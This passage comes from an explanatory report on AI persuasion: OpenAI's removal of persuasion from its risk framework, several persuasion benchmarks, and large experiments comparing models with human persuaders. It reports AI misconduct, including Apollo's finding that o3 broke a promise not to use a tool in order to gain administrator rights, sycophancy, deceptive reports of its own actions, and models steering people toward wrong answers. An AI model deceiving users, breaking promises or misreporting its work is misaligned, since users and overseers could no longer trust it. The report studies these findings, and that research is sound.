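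The final criterion, "instantaneous or irremediable", is the only technical reason Mowshowitz could find for the exclusion. He traces it to Meta, whose framework OpenAI acknowledges influenced its criteria. He thinks it makes some sense, since a company can reasonably leave out harms that people can still deal with after they begin. A false rumour usually spreads over days or weeks, which gives journalists and officials time to answer it. Persuasion can also be used to correct false beliefs that earlier persuasion created. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

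Mowshowitz objects that people who have come to trust a manipulative model may not want anyone to correct them, and may defend the model against its critics. He adds that a model at the Critical level could presumably convince its testers, and perhaps other AI systems, that it was harmless. He thinks this problem begins well below that level.

The strength of this argument depends on how powerful the persuasion is. Experiments have found shifts of a few points, and nothing in those results suggests that readers lose the ability to change their minds back. The argument is much stronger for a model that someone talks to every day for a year, because by then the person may be asking the same model whether to trust it.

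OpenAI also seems to have applied this criterion more loosely to AI self-improvement. It says it tracks that capability because the risk is "potentially irremediable" and could cause severe harms that are hard to predict. Mowshowitz could say the same of extreme persuasion. But OpenAI has a clearer idea of what to measure in AI research, where it can time how long a model takes to do a researcher's work. This difference concerns measurability, the criterion on which OpenAI's position is strongest.

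Leaving persuasion out of the tracked categories is therefore defensible, but its absence from the research categories is harder to defend, because a capability belongs there if it could "cause or contribute to" severe harm. OpenAI's description of one research category, long-range autonomy, covers a model that carries out something like a cyberattack without human direction, including "successful social engineering attacks when needed". Social engineering means tricking people into giving away access or information, so OpenAI accepts that at least this kind of manipulation can contribute to severe harm.

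### Removing the label does not make persuasion harmless

OpenAI explains in a footnote that its wider safety work covers many harms below the severe threshold, and that the high bar is meant to give the worst risks the attention they need. It did not say that persuasive models are safe, and leaving persuasion out of a framework for catastrophic risks does not imply that it needs no safeguards.

OpenAI changed where it handles persuasion risk and withdrew its commitment to measure it, without announcing any finding that the risk had fallen. The headline on Goldman and Kahn's article, that OpenAI "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk", could give the impression that OpenAI had once rated its models Critical for persuasion. It had rated o1 and GPT-4.5 two levels below Critical, the top level of the old scale.

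Some critics objected to the high bar itself. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision ignores context. She said persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI and people under authoritarian governments. OpenAI can answer that it deals with harm to individuals elsewhere, but then protecting a lonely teenager, for example, depends on rules and monitoring that the framework does not govern.

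Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called "downgrading deception" a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive. OpenAI kept deception that a model might use to escape oversight as a research concern, but stopped testing how well a model could deceive the public on a customer's behalf. Etzioni also wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. Saving money on tests is an unlikely motive, since the two used for GPT-4.5 were games between models that cost little to run. Avoiding a High rating, which would have required more safeguards before release, is a more plausible motive, but he offered no evidence for it.

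Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems seemed to be approaching them. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that OpenAI's recent models had risen to Medium for persuasion. But Medium ranged from the persuasiveness of a decent opinion piece to just below that of a national political leader. The old tests could not show how close the models were to the top of that range, so they can't settle whether Bogen's concern was justified.

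Mowshowitz regretted the loss of Low and Medium because the four levels had let outsiders discuss degrees of risk. On a scale from 1 for Low to 4 for Critical, he had once given GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, about 1.5 for persuasion, the lowest of his scores in five areas. Under the new system, OpenAI can say only whether a model has reached High, and it doesn't have to say this for persuasion.

Some criticism of the new framework focused on risks other than persuasion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the site AI Lab Watch, called the new version clearly better structured but "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks", meaning the danger that models pursue aims of their own.

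### What OpenAI has published since

The next day, OpenAI (2025) released a system card for two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, the first card under the new framework. It reported no persuasion tests, whereas the o1 card in December had reported four and the GPT-4.5 card in February had reported two.

Some results in the o3 card still concern manipulation. OpenAI tested whether the models would produce extremist propaganda, and found that o3 gave no unsafe answers and that o4-mini correctly refused 28 of 30 requests. This test measured the models' willingness to write propaganda, not how effective it would have been. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, reported a case in which o3 had to promise not to use a certain tool in order to receive administrator rights. It made the promise and then used the tool. A false promise made to gain something is manipulation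 by most definitions, but Apollo was studying whether the model would deceive its users in pursuit of a goal, not how well it could change someone's mind.

By August, OpenAI was paying more attention to how its models treat their own users. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports on sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The company had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o that spring because it was sycophantic. On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

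An ordinary persuasion test could easily miss this problem. Suppose a man tells a model that his doctor is lying to him, and the model agrees warmly. If he rated his belief at 95 out of 100 beforehand and 97 afterwards, the test would record a change of only two points, even though the model may have encouraged him to stop treatment.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5 for deception, meaning answers that misrepresent the model's own reasoning or actions. When OpenAI deliberately broke the web browsing tools, the reasoning version of GPT-5 gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for o3. The lower rate helps people who rely on the model's account of its work, but a model that reports its own actions honestly might still write a very effective misleading advertisement for a customer.

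The same card mentions research on emotional dependency, which OpenAI calls hard to measure, partly because it currently appears to be rare. Emotional dependency is closer to the long-term influence that worried Mowshowitz. OpenAI said it was developing tests with clinicians and other researchers.

In the card, OpenAI presents GPT-5 as better at writing, which it lists among ChatGPT's three most common uses. The new framework makes publishing persuasion results optional, so OpenAI can still publish them beside such claims. The framework doesn't show whether OpenAI has done so for any model up to GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model in late 2026.

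OpenAI also reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency. Respect for human agency is a sensible basis for a rule against manipulation, but a model could follow such a rule and still be extremely persuasive by giving good reasons. To find out whether a model follows the rule, OpenAI would need to measure the model's propensity to manipulate.

### Manipulation returns in a legal document

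OpenAI brought persuasion back into a formal risk policy in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI (2026) announced the new framework as an addition to the Preparedness Framework, which "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

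This document sets a far lower threshold for serious harm, which includes a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI's argument that persuasion isn't severe enough would be harder to make under this threshold, at least for a campaign that set off a deadly riot.

OpenAI nevertheless treats manipulation differently from the other three risks. It estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and sets three tiers of capability for each. It sets no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach to that risk "exploratory due to its nascency as a systemic risk area". It repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

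The novelty of the subject is a weak excuse for not tracking it. OpenAI had already defined four levels of persuasion risk in 2023, and it wrote tiers for loss of control even though it describes most of them as exploratory. Anthropic's two tiers for harmful manipulation and its simulated influence campaigns have faults, but they at least give outsiders a result to criticise. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion.

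Monitoring, which OpenAI prefers, is better suited to catching large, repetitive campaigns than a small number of careful deceptions. In the Zurich experiment, the researchers' accounts posted only about 1,500 comments over four months, and each looked like an ordinary forum reply. A test before release wouldn't have caught the researchers either, but forums could have learned from it how convincing such comments might be.

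In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework again. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), it did so because its forthcoming Astra model had been found to have possibly reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and because another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Both events concern hacking, so the rewrite is not evidence that OpenAI had reconsidered its position on persuasion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which confirmed the model's Critical rating on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 framework.

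## Benchmarks that treat persuasion as a skill to improve or a risk to reduce

OpenAI's 2023 framework gave more persuasive models a higher risk rating. Other researchers who have built persuasion benchmarks disagree about whether a higher score is worse. Researchers at Adobe trained a model to score higher, while researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tables that mark lower scores as better.

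### Learning from likes on company tweets

For Adobe's benchmark in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2025) began with 168 million tweets that businesses and other organisations had posted since 2007. A famous brand gets more likes than an obscure one whatever it writes, so likes alone don't show which wording works. The researchers therefore looked for pairs of tweets from the same account, posted within 45 days of each other, that had similar meanings but very different numbers of likes.

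Filtering removed replies, news accounts and accounts that posted more than ten times a day. The hour and day of posting explained 11% of the variation in likes before filtering and 1.3% after. The final set has about 1.57 million pairs, some of which match a company's accounts in different countries.

The matching removes much of the brand's influence, but it doesn't fully isolate the wording. In one published example, Greenpeace New Zealand called a step against plastic bags a win for the oceans and got 14 likes. Eighteen days later it announced a "huge win for the oceans" over seabed mining and got 356. In another pair, the two tweets advertise different graphics cards. Readers may have responded to the news or the product more than to the phrasing.

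A like is also weak evidence of persuasion. Greenpeace supporters can like a tweet without changing their minds, and people can like a joke about trainers without buying a pair. Singh and colleagues defend the word "persuasion" by arguing that their rankings of models carry over to other tasks, such as predicting how many people will read a company's blog post.

### How Adobe raised the score

Some of the benchmark's tasks test prediction. In one, a model sees two tweets and picks the one that got more likes. GPT-4o was right about 57% of the time without examples to learn from, compared with 50% for guessing. People may not be much better at this. The researchers found almost no relationship between budget and clicks across more than 1,000 of a large company's advertisements.

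In the main writing task, a model rewrites the less-liked tweet to get more likes, sometimes with a new image. In other tasks, it writes a tweet based on keywords or a web page, or adapts one for another country.

Posting every rewrite would be impractical, so the researchers trained a judging model, called Oracle, to predict which of two tweets would get more likes. They trained it on all the pairs, including those reserved for testing. It still picked the wrong tweet in nearly one pair in five, which suggests that likes depend on much besides the text.

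Oracle then judged a tournament between the models and the original human tweets. The results are Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning. The last column below is calculated from these ratings.

| Writer | Elo rating | Chance of beating the better-liked human tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Better-liked human tweet | 1357 | – |
| Adobe's trained model | 1304 | 42% |
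| GPT-4o | 1251 | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 1213 | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1092 | 18% |
| Less-liked human tweet | 979 | 10% |
| The same model before training | 877 | 6% |

Singh and colleagues write in their abstract that GPT-4o "loses only 36%" of the time to the best human persuader, but by their own ratings it loses about 65% of the time. The "best human persuader" is the better-liked tweet in each pair.

They trained Vicuna, a small open model, on 3 million tweets. It practised predicting likes, writing tweets to get a given number of likes, and turning the less-liked tweet of a pair into the better-liked one. The last exercise raised its rating from 1195 to 1293. Having it revise its own rewrites over three rounds added the final 11 points. It still rated below the better-liked human tweets on every task. A variant also trained on explanations of why one tweet did better than another narrowly beat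 those tweets on two tasks.

Using Oracle as the judge probably favours the trained model, because both started as Vicuna and learned from the same collection of tweets. The trained model may have learned what scores well with Oracle as much as what people like. Adobe could test this by posting a sample of the rewrites and counting the likes.

The researchers compared the trained model's predictions with human responses. In one test, using data from Anthropic's 2024 study, the model received a participant's first rating of a claim and the argument the participant read, then predicted the second rating. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the actual second ratings, up from 0.07 before training. But most participants in Anthropic's study kept their first rating or raised it by one point, so repeating the first rating would probably have predicted the second one better. The test also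 measures how well a model predicts persuasion, not how persuasively it writes.

Singh and colleagues list advertising and public campaigns on vaccine hesitancy and drug addiction as uses for persuasive models. They also discuss misuse, and their terms for the dataset ban political campaigning, lobbying, spam and passing off a model's text as human. Political uses are hard to separate from permitted ones because the data contain political messages. One published pair consists of two attacks by the Environmental Defense Fund on Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency. A model that learns which attack got more likes learns something useful to political campaigners.

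The paper is about improving persuasion, but it also contains a warning for regulators, based on the same scores. Some laws and bills single out AI models by the amount of computing used to train them. Singh and colleagues argue that such limits miss persuasion, because their small model outscored much larger ones after the right training.

### Rewriting a text to sound more persuasive

In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) set out to measure persuasive language as a style of writing. They took short texts from clickbait headlines, ChangeMyView, conversations about giving to charity, US presidential debates, and news articles containing propaganda techniques. Three models rewrote them, half to sound more persuasive and half less, which produced 2,697 pairs of an original and a rewrite.

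Three people chose the text with more persuasive language from each pair and rated it marginally, moderately or heavily more persuasive. Their instructions were to judge the language, not whether it had persuaded them. All had degrees in the arts or humanities, because the researchers wanted readers with practice in analysing texts. Their agreement was fairly good, at 0.61 on a measure where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

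The researchers then trained a scoring program to predict these judgements, so that they could test new models without hiring more readers. Its predictions correlated with the human scores at 0.845, compared with 0.388 for a much cruder method that uses only the difference in length between the two texts. Length therefore helps predict which text people will call persuasive, but the program has clearly learned more than that.

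Length still affects the benchmark. While building the dataset, the researchers asked the models to keep each rewrite about as long as the original. When they dropped this limit for GPT-4, its rewrites scored much higher for persuasiveness. A longer text has room for an extra reason or emotional appeal, so the program isn't necessarily giving higher scores for length itself. But the researchers then compared the models without the limit, so a model could do better partly by writing more.

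Words typical of the "more persuasive" rewrites include "truly", "must", "shocking" and "absolutely", while the "less persuasive" ones use more words like "might", "potentially" and "some". But on the real ChangeMyView, Tan and colleagues had found that hedges were more common in replies that changed someone's view, and that very intense language was associated with failure. High scores may therefore go to a style that works badly on people who want a serious discussion. The human judges' choices also fit this explanation. When models tried to make ChangeMyView comments more persuasive, the judges picked the rewrite over the original no more reliably than chance. Pauli and colleagues suspect that the jargon in those comments made the task harder.

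The models' rewrites were also harder to read than the originals, averaging 51 on a standard readability scale, compared with 68 for the originals. Scores of 60 to 70 correspond to plain English. An editor might well prefer the originals, despite their lower persuasion scores.

All five models in the comparison could use more or less persuasive language when asked. Only the smallest was significantly worse than the others at increasing it, and Meta's Llama 3 was the best at reducing it. When asked only to paraphrase, the models tended to make the text less persuasive. But Llama 3 made most texts more persuasive when it was given the role of a tabloid journalist, even if asked only to paraphrase. In the role of a politician, it used more persuasive language the further right its assigned politics were.

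Pauli and colleagues expect the scores to help people choose a model for a particular use, and to help developers reduce unwanted persuasive language. Someone editing a fundraising letter could choose a model with a high score, while someone summarising the news could choose one with a low score. Dementaviciute and colleagues have since run the rewriting test on fifteen models, most of them newer.

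### A table where lower is better

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the Shanghai researchers Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) test persuasion alongside hacking, deception and other dangers. They had ten recent models play an "influencer" who tries to change the opinion of a "voter", played by the same language model each time. After several rounds of conversation, the voter stated its opinion again, and the researchers compared this with its first answer. In one experiment the influencer tried to reverse the voter's attitude, and in another to manipulate the voter's vote. The table shows six of the ten models.

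| Influencer | Average attitude shift | Success in reversing attitude | Success in manipulating vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.21 | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.87 | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 4.37 | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 3.64 | 82.2% | 94.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 3.37 | 95.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.69 | 82.6% | 65.3% |

"Reversing" overstates the result, because the attitude experiment counts any movement towards the target as a success. A voter who ends up slightly less opposed counts the same as one who changes sides. This is why MiniMax-M2.1 has a higher success rate than Seed-OSS-36B but a lower average shift.

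The models' ranking also changes between the two experiments. Doubao Seed 1.8, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had the lowest success rate at changing attitudes and the highest at manipulating votes. Only GPT-5.2 did comparatively badly on all three measures. The success rates don't show whether it was less able or less willing to persuade.

Liu and colleagues define persuasion and manipulation together as a significant shift in opinion through dialogue, "especially" when the influence is hidden or unfair. The success rate does not account for how fair or open the influence was.

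The near-perfect rates probably reflect the voter's susceptibility as much as the influencers' skill. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models yield too easily, which they blame partly on training that rewards pleasing the user. They retrained two models from Alibaba's Qwen family to resist persuasion, and the average shift in the smaller one fell by 62%, even though the persuaders were no less skilful.

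That training could help protect an AI assistant that negotiates with a seller's chatbot, for example. But a resistant model also has to recognise a good argument. The training rewards the model for keeping its strongly held opinions, so it could also make the model less likely to correct its mistakes.

The evidence from human participants comes from older models. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an earlier version of the same assessment, included conversations with people and put most models in a "yellow zone" for persuasion, which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release. For the ten newer models, Liu and colleagues report only conversations with the model voter.

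### What makes a higher score good or bad?

Differences in topic explain some of the disagreement. A company that writes a livelier tweet about sandwiches does little harm, while a model that can change votes could do a great deal. But the topics overlap. Adobe's data include political attacks, and Shanghai AI Lab says its tests with people represent several situations, including marketing, the main use Adobe has in mind.

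The instructions given to the models are a poor guide to whether the researchers want more persuasion or less. The rewriting dataset has the most openly manipulative instructions. Its prompt suggests "loaded language", "name labelling" and "exaggeration", yet Pauli and colleagues treat the result as a style that can be used well or badly. The Shanghai influencer has to lead the voter gradually towards an opinion chosen in advance, which both con artists and patient teachers do.

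Whether a benchmark treats persuasion as a skill or a risk doesn't depend on truth either, because none of the three scores takes truth into account. Adobe came closest to checking it, using GPT-4o to compare the facts in the trained model's rewrites with those in the original tweets. GPT-4o judged about 94% of the rewrites consistent, a higher share than for the pairs of human tweets. This is good evidence that the model didn't raise its score mainly by inventing facts, but a faithful rewrite of a misleading advertisement is still misleading. Pauli and colleagues warn that models may fabricate content when they make a text more persuasive, but didn't check whether theirs had.

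Whether a high score counts as good or bad therefore depends mainly on the researchers' purpose. A health ministry that wants a model to encourage vaccination could reverse the ranking in the Shanghai table without rerunning any conversations, and a safety team could do the same with Adobe's ratings. A benchmark would have to separate honest requests from manipulative ones for its design to justify the direction of its scores. It could then count success at honest requests in a model's favour and success at manipulative ones against it.

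### What a developer could claim

A developer whose model did well on Adobe's writing task could truthfully say that it rewrites brand posts in ways that a program trained on past likes predicts will be popular. The developer would have to post the rewritten tweets and count their likes before promising more likes, and would also have to measure sales before promising more sales.

A high score on the rewriting test would support the claim that the model can make a short text sound more persuasive, as judged by a program that imitates educated readers. The developer should report the length of the rewrites with the score. It would need separate tests to claim that the rewrites are better written or that they change people's minds.

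Gemini 3 Pro moved the stated attitude of another language model, which played a voter, in the intended direction in 98.8% of conversations. That would be an odd result for Google to advertise, and it doesn't show that the model could do the same to a person. OpenAI would have to be just as careful about presenting GPT-5.2's lower score as a sign of low risk, since the model was less successful than most of the others but still moved the voter in more than four out of five conversations.

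## Large experiments on whether facts or falsehoods do the persuading

The benchmarks built on tweets, rewritten texts and model voters do not measure truth. In several large experiments since 2025, researchers asked people for their opinions before and after they talked with a model, then fact-checked what the model had told them. The results help show whether a high persuasion score reflects good argument.

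### Conversations on 707 political issues

The largest of these experiments appear in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which *Science* published in December 2025. Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and their colleagues ran them with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 models about a political issue.

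Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with the model for two to ten turns. The model argued for a position the researchers had chosen, using one of eight approaches, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or giving facts and evidence. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. In the average condition, participants' final agreement was 9.4 points higher than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

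Conversation persuaded people more than a single text. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with it moved them by 3.6 points more. A month after participants talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

### What the 51% and the 27% are percentages of

According to the study's abstract, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting by as much as 27%. Post-training is the further training a model receives after its initial training on a large body of text. Both percentages are relative increases in the size of the effect, not shares of people who changed their minds. The models moved opinion by 8.34 points when prompted only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.60 points, or 27% more, when prompted to concentrate on facts and evidence.

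For the post-training, the researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the tested model wrote at least twelve possible replies, and this "reward model" picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9. The 51% figure apparently refers to this increase over the same model without the reward model.

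The table sets the main gains beside their baselines. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Change | Points added | Effect without it | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, two open Llama models | 2.32 | 7.3 | 32% |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 | 6% |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.26 | 8.34 | 27% |
| Ten times more computing in training (predicted) | 1.59 | 10.6 | 15% |
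| Personalisation | 0.43 | 8.5 | 5% |

The 51% is therefore a best case. The reward model did little for commercial models such as GPT-4.5, perhaps because their replies to the same message were too similar to offer much choice. The low ranking of scale also depends on how large an increase in scale is considered. A hundredfold increase in computing is predicted to add 3.19 points, more than the best prompt did. But the researchers found no reliable link between scale and persuasion among the commercial models, and two versions of GPT-4o that were presumably the same size differed by 3.50 points.

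Personalisation never added more than a point, whether the models received the person's own reasons for an opinion or had extra training on personal details such as age and party. The average benefit was plausibly between 0.22 and 0.64 points, a far more precise estimate than the Zurich experiment on Reddit could give. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear benefit from interaction either, which conflicts with the much larger British result.

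### More claims, and a smaller share of them true

The researchers traced much of the persuasion to what they call information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Any statement that someone could look up counts, whether it is true or false. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims of fact per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

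Another model then searched the web and scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, a generous standard that 81% of the claims met. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which reuses the procedure, points out that the scores also depend on what a search finds at the time.

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. With the prompt for facts and evidence, 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

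Among open models with identical post-training, however, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasion about the same. Developers can therefore make a model more persuasive without making it less accurate, although the two quickest methods in the study increased persuasion and reduced accuracy.

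The number of accurate claims can also rise while their share falls. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would produce an effect of 15.9 points, with 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average condition had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That works out to about sixteen true claims and seven false ones, up from about five true and one false. Someone who remembered only the true claims would be much better informed than before, but they couldn't tell from the conversation which claims were true.

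Across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims made no detectable difference to persuasion once the researchers had allowed for the total number of claims. In one condition they told a large Llama model to use made-up information. The model was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the ordinary prompt for facts, a difference that could easily be chance. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points.

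In Anthropic's 2024 study, by contrast, the prompt that let the model make things up produced the most persuasive arguments. Each argument was a single short text on an unfamiliar topic, where one striking false statistic might matter more than it does among twenty other claims.

AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary of the Science study, stresses that the results do not imply that inaccurate claims persuade better than accurate ones. It suggests that a model making many claims eventually runs out of reliable facts and turns to less reliable ones. That is plausible, and researchers could test it by checking whether claims get less accurate as a conversation goes on.

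### Steering people to right and wrong answers

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, studied persuasion using quiz questions, whose answers can be marked right or wrong, unlike most political opinions. The 888 quiz-takers each answered ten two-choice questions on trivia, common illusions and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers.

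Some quiz-takers worked alone, while the rest chatted about each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. These quiz-takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

| Who advised the quiz-taker | Correct answers | Change from working alone |
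|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | – |
| A person arguing for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| A person arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 points |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points |

Earnings increased with accuracy. If each correct answer had paid £1, someone working alone would have earned about £7.00 on the ten questions. They would have earned about £8.20 with honest advice from Claude on every question, and about £5.50 with dishonest advice.

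Claude's honest advice raised people's accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, and its dishonest advice lowered it by 15.1. But people got 70.2% right on their own, so their accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. The honest advice produced 41% of the possible gain of 29.8 points, and the dishonest advice produced 22% of the possible loss of 70.2 points. For the human persuaders, the figures are 26% and 11%. By this rough measure, honest advice was more effective than dishonest advice, whether it came from Claude or from humans.

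That advantage was too small for an unreliable adviser to improve accuracy overall. Average accuracy over the two kinds of question was 70.2% with human persuaders, the same as with no adviser, and 68.8% with Claude. A more persuasive adviser helps people only if it is honest well over half the time.

In a follow-up, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 17.5 points when it argued for the wrong one. When Liu and colleagues compared the model with the human persuaders from the first experiment, it did better only at misleading people.

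The quiz-takers grew warier of Claude as the quiz went on. On the first question, Claude persuaded people about 13 percentage points more often than the human persuaders did, but this lead shrank by about a point with each question. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After a quiz-taker had confidently kept a right answer that Claude argued against, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Human persuaders did not lose trust in this way. People could apparently check Claude's advice against what they already knew, which is much harder on subjects they know little about.

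*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a 2026 study, examines how persuaders steer people towards wrong answers. It found false statements in 51% of the models' conversations and 49% of the human persuaders'. True but misleading statements appeared in 37% of the models' conversations and 25% of the humans'. Persuaders who misled or flattered were more likely to succeed, while those who appealed to authority were more likely to fail. These are correlations, and the judges agreed least about what was misleading. A fact-checker would miss true but misleading statements, but these almost never appeared without a false one, so the fact-checker would usually still have caught the persuader.

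### What larger models add

Larger models usually write better, so a link between size and persuasion could support the idea that good writing persuades. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason behind such a link. They had 24 models write messages of about 200 words on ten US policy issues, then measured the opinions of 25,982 Americans, most of whom had read one message.

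A model of average size shifted readers' views by 5.8 points, and a tenfold increase in size added about 2.9, so each further point requires a far larger model. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the most advanced models in the test, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

The researchers then checked whether each message was in understandable English, was on topic, and argued for the correct side. Models that typically failed one of these checks persuaded nobody. After the researchers adjusted for the checks, larger models had only a small advantage, which was no longer statistically significant. Message length, reading level, and the use of moral or emotional language did not predict persuasion either.

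Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their design can't prove that coherence is the reason, since it may be correlated with some other quality they didn't measure. Coherence also probably doesn't explain Anthropic's earlier trend across model generations, because even the weakest Claude model in that study could presumably stay on topic.

As a measure of writing quality, a persuasion score separates models that can write a coherent argument from those that can't. But the best models of 2024 already passed all three checks every time, and a single-message score may be little help in judging which of two such models writes better.

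### Level with people on average, ahead of experts in conversation

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled twelve comparisons between models and people from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The pooled figure was 0.02 in the models' favour, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09. If individual answers on a 100-point scale typically vary by 25 points, a g of 0.02 is a lead of half a point.

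A year later, models were clearly more persuasive than even experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy issues with either a human persuader or a recent model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, without telling them which. The human persuaders included laypeople from an online panel, tournament winners (the top 87 of 1,154 contestants in four earlier rounds of persuasion), and 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

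| Human persuaders | Shift they caused | Models' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours practising against the model and studying what it would have said in their place. No individual human persuader in these comparisons did better than the models' average once the researchers had allowed for chance.

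The pooled result of 0.02 is compatible with these findings. It measures the gap between models and people, so it means the two were about equally persuasive, not that the models persuaded nobody. It also averages results that differ widely. For example, six results of +0.24 and six of −0.20 would give the same 0.02. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the variation between their results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance.

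The seven studies also used older models, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the search ended in May 2025. Two of the twelve results are ratings of how effective a message seemed, not changes of opinion. When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies in date order, the average moved from slightly below the human level to slightly above it.

Probably the most important difference is that seven of the twelve results come from single messages. When a model and a person each write a 200-word text, the model gains nothing from being fast. In the 2026 conversations, the models averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues ran a version that made the models write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to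 zero.

When Hölbling and colleagues analysed conversation format, subject and model together, they did find that models do better in conversation. But with only twelve results, patterns can easily be noise. The analysis also ranked GPT-3 models above GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe. The experiment with slowed-down models is much stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the pace and length themselves.

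The rules made things harder for the human persuaders. To keep them from using AI, the researchers blocked copying and pasting, and nobody could start typing while waiting for a reply. A canvasser with a file of prepared answers might have narrowed the gap. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked with, and a trusted friend might do better than a debater or a model.

### Does it matter whether the claims are true?

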